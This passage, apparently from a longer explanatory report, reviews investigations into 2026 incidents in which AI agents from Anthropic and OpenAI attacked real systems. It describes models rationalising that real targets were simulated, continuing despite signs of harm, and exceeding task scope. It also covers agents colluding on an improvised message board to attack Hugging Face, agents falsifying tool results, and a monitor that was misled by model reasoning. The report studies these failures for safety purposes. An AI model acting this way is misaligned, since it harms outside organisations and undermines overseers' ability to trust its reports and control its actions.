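By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was attributing the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and recklessness, but it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

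Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness is continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but has examined it less closely than the other three.

### Reading the reasoning

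The investigators started with the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 reached the real internet around action 30 of nearly 1,900. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

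The model concluded that it was in a simulated exercise partly because it did not recognise the authorities vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it interpreted them as scripted actors in the exercise. A model that treats realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation can keep believing it is in one whatever it finds.

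The July explanation mostly took this reasoning at face value. In September, the investigators paid more attention to Mythos 5's failure to systematically test whether the internet was real, even though, by its own account, the answer determined whether its plan was acceptable. In five places, it responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of these remarks came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it was indifferent to harm.

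The other models gave different accounts. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it assumed the site was part of the exercise because it could reach it from the test network and the names matched. The research model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a sealed replica.

Laboratory tests had already shown that written reasoning can omit what influenced a model. Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It still trusts the reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although that experience did not prevent the mistake in July.

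### Asking the models follow-up questions

The investigators also cut off the transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

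The model had meanwhile found more evidence that the internet was real, so the evidence doesn't explain its growing confidence. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that Mythos 5 knowingly took actions that might be harmful. But the question may have prompted the model to consider a possibility it wasn't considering when it acted.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. According to Anthropic, such contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate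 each time.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but it is a reason for operators to be cautious about explanations that a model addresses to them.

In 89% of cases, Opus 4.7 answered that its target was a real company, and in 75% it answered that it was authorised to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model always conceded that it had no permission. The follow-up was strongly leading, so the concession is poor evidence that Opus 4.7 knew it lacked permission during the attack.

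The research model's admissions have a similar weakness. The investigators told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of them it also changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. These answers show that the model could recognise the bias once someone had described it, but not that it had noticed the bias earlier.

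### Re-running the models with edited evidence

Resampling is an intervention test on a saved transcript. The investigators chose a point in the transcript, edited the model's context, and had the model continue from there many times. A language model then judged whether each continuation contained the action they were studying.

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was simulated. If so, making the internet look more real should have made it act less often. They made this change just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, much as before. In one re-run, it wrote that the package index looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding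 regardless".

Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to stop the model. This is plausible, but the edits may have changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it believed. After the re-runs from this point and an earlier one, the investigators asked it about real-world impact. It acknowledged possible impact in 17% of re-runs with evidence that the setting was real, compared with 10% without any edits, and the margins of error overlapped. If the evidence made the model only slightly less sure that the setting was fake, it might well have written a caveat and carried on.

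A stronger edit did change its actions. When one line of output explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Its belief that the system was simulated therefore seems to have had some influence. "I was going to do this unless something proved that it was real" might be a more accurate account than "I did this because it was a simulation".

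The investigators also found an influence that Mythos 5 had not given as a reason. The model never stopped unless they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and whether it stopped then depended on how recently the reminder had appeared.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

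The model's recent activity apparently made it more likely to continue. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models.

Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but part of the exercise, so the investigators could test two possible reasons for its actions separately. They added either evidence that the company was real or evidence that the model lacked permission.

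| Change to the transcript | Acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system refusing access | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In the re-runs with the notice on the company's system, most of the remaining actions only read information. The results support the model's account, because its assumption that it had permission affected its actions and further proof that the company was real did not. But the model hardly ever checked that assumption in its reasoning, where it questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of re-runs.

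The research model's decision to stop was much less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When the investigators re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped.

Recognising that the company was real was therefore part of why the model stopped, but the model usually continued despite recognising this. If every ten further actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

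The investigators also re-ran the task with instructions that let the model end it without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target was down. This suggests that it had kept going before partly because it had no way to quit, so an explanation that mentioned only its beliefs about the internet would be incomplete.

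These experiments are limited because a Claude model had to invent the results of later tool calls. The re-runs also kept everything the model had done before the chosen point, so some harmful actions may just have continued a pattern already in the transcript. Language models graded the results, and Anthropic could not check every judgement they made. It is more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited runs than in any single percentage.

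### Showing the evidence to fresh instances

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 had misread the evidence because it could not recognise a real system. They showed separate instances of the model each tool result on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. These instances classed 79% of the results as probably real, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of cases.

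The two figures measure different things, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the 1% counts remarks the model made without being asked. The model's reasoning didn't address the question in 27% of cases, but this doesn't explain most of the gap, because in the other 72% it treated the result as simulated. The percentages also seem to cover only part of the transcript. The 1% is based on three remarks, which would be about 1% of 270 actions but well under 1% of the full 1,900.

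The fresh instances also lacked the context of the incident, including the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, at least at first. The comparison therefore shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system and that the context changed how it interpreted them, but not how much of that change was unreasonable.

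The gap was smaller for the research model. Fresh instances classed 66% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation as real, while the model had classed 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 was somewhat more biased, but part of the difference is because the research model was investigating the question at the time.

### Examining internal activations

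The investigators also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely they resemble the activations that typically come before a particular word.

Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not write down.

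The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions, so investigators may be checking one plausible account against another. It described some of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing, which could be a sign of rationalisation or could simply reflect that those answers argued for continuing.

The investigators found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signs in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. At the same rate, however, fewer than one answer in a group of 15 would show such signs on average, so a comparison with a small group would prove little. Anthropic regards the activation results as inconclusive by themselves.

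### How well the three accounts held up

| Model and decision | Reason it gave | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes the package | The internet is simulated | Evidence of reality barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | The company is part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission greatly reduced the attacks |
| Research model stops its attack | The company is real | It never stopped with a fictional name, but rarely stopped with the real one |

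Opus 4.7's account was the most faithful, although the belief it cited was false and the model had done little to check it. Mythos 5's account was the least reliable, but the evidence doesn't show that the model was lying. The investigators found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Biased reasoning can produce an account that seems sincere but misrepresents how the model would respond if its stated belief were in doubt.

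Such an account can also persuade others. Anthropic had an automated monitor review the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results.

Anthropic also recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake. The model was right this time, so these runs can't show what the newer models would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

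The company then looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training and found no single one. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Anthropic had also removed some exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Like the faulty sensor in the taxi, a training flaw may cause an action without being the agent's reason for it, so even an honest account from Mythos 5 might not have mentioned the flaw.

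Anthropic was investigating its own models, so an outside check would be valuable. The company has released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn does not provide that check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August report. The study of Anthropic's research that METR published in November is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

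### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI, in July 2026, involved far more agents. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

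Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and the contents of the message board. Language models analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled every motive each agent had expressed.

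| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis labelled about 60 agents as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how they had been scored.

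The agents' situation supports the conclusion. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, so they had little to gain by stealing them. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, but the agents' false belief can still explain what they did.

Their behaviour also supports another motive they expressed, helping one another. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the group, even though this risked failing their own tasks. That risk makes the experiments better evidence than a written wish to help, but they don't show where the tendency came from. One researcher suggested that the agents' training in collaboration might be responsible, but the investigation did not cover training.

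Unlike Mythos 5, many of these agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their task. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An operator could learn from this reasoning what they would most want to know, that the agent was exceeding its task. They couldn't learn how much the impossible task and the other agents' behavior each influenced the decision, because nobody re-ran it with a solvable task or without the other agents.

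Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model, an internal OpenAI system behind about 95% of the agents, because they had no way to query it. Their account of its motives therefore depends mainly on the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. But they had many more agents to compare, and they could check the agents' reasoning against messages and behaviour. The messages also have to be read cautiously, because agents sometimes wrote them to persuade others.

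The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

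Some of the records were also unreliable. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool results that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. These problems affect the account of any single agent more than the broad finding about the scorer, which appears across many agents and messages.

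OpenAI could test that finding if it still has a working copy of the internal model. It could return agents to the moment before they joined the attack and tell some of them, truthfully, that the scorer would not read their transcripts. If information about the scorer was their main reason for joining, far fewer of those agents should do so.
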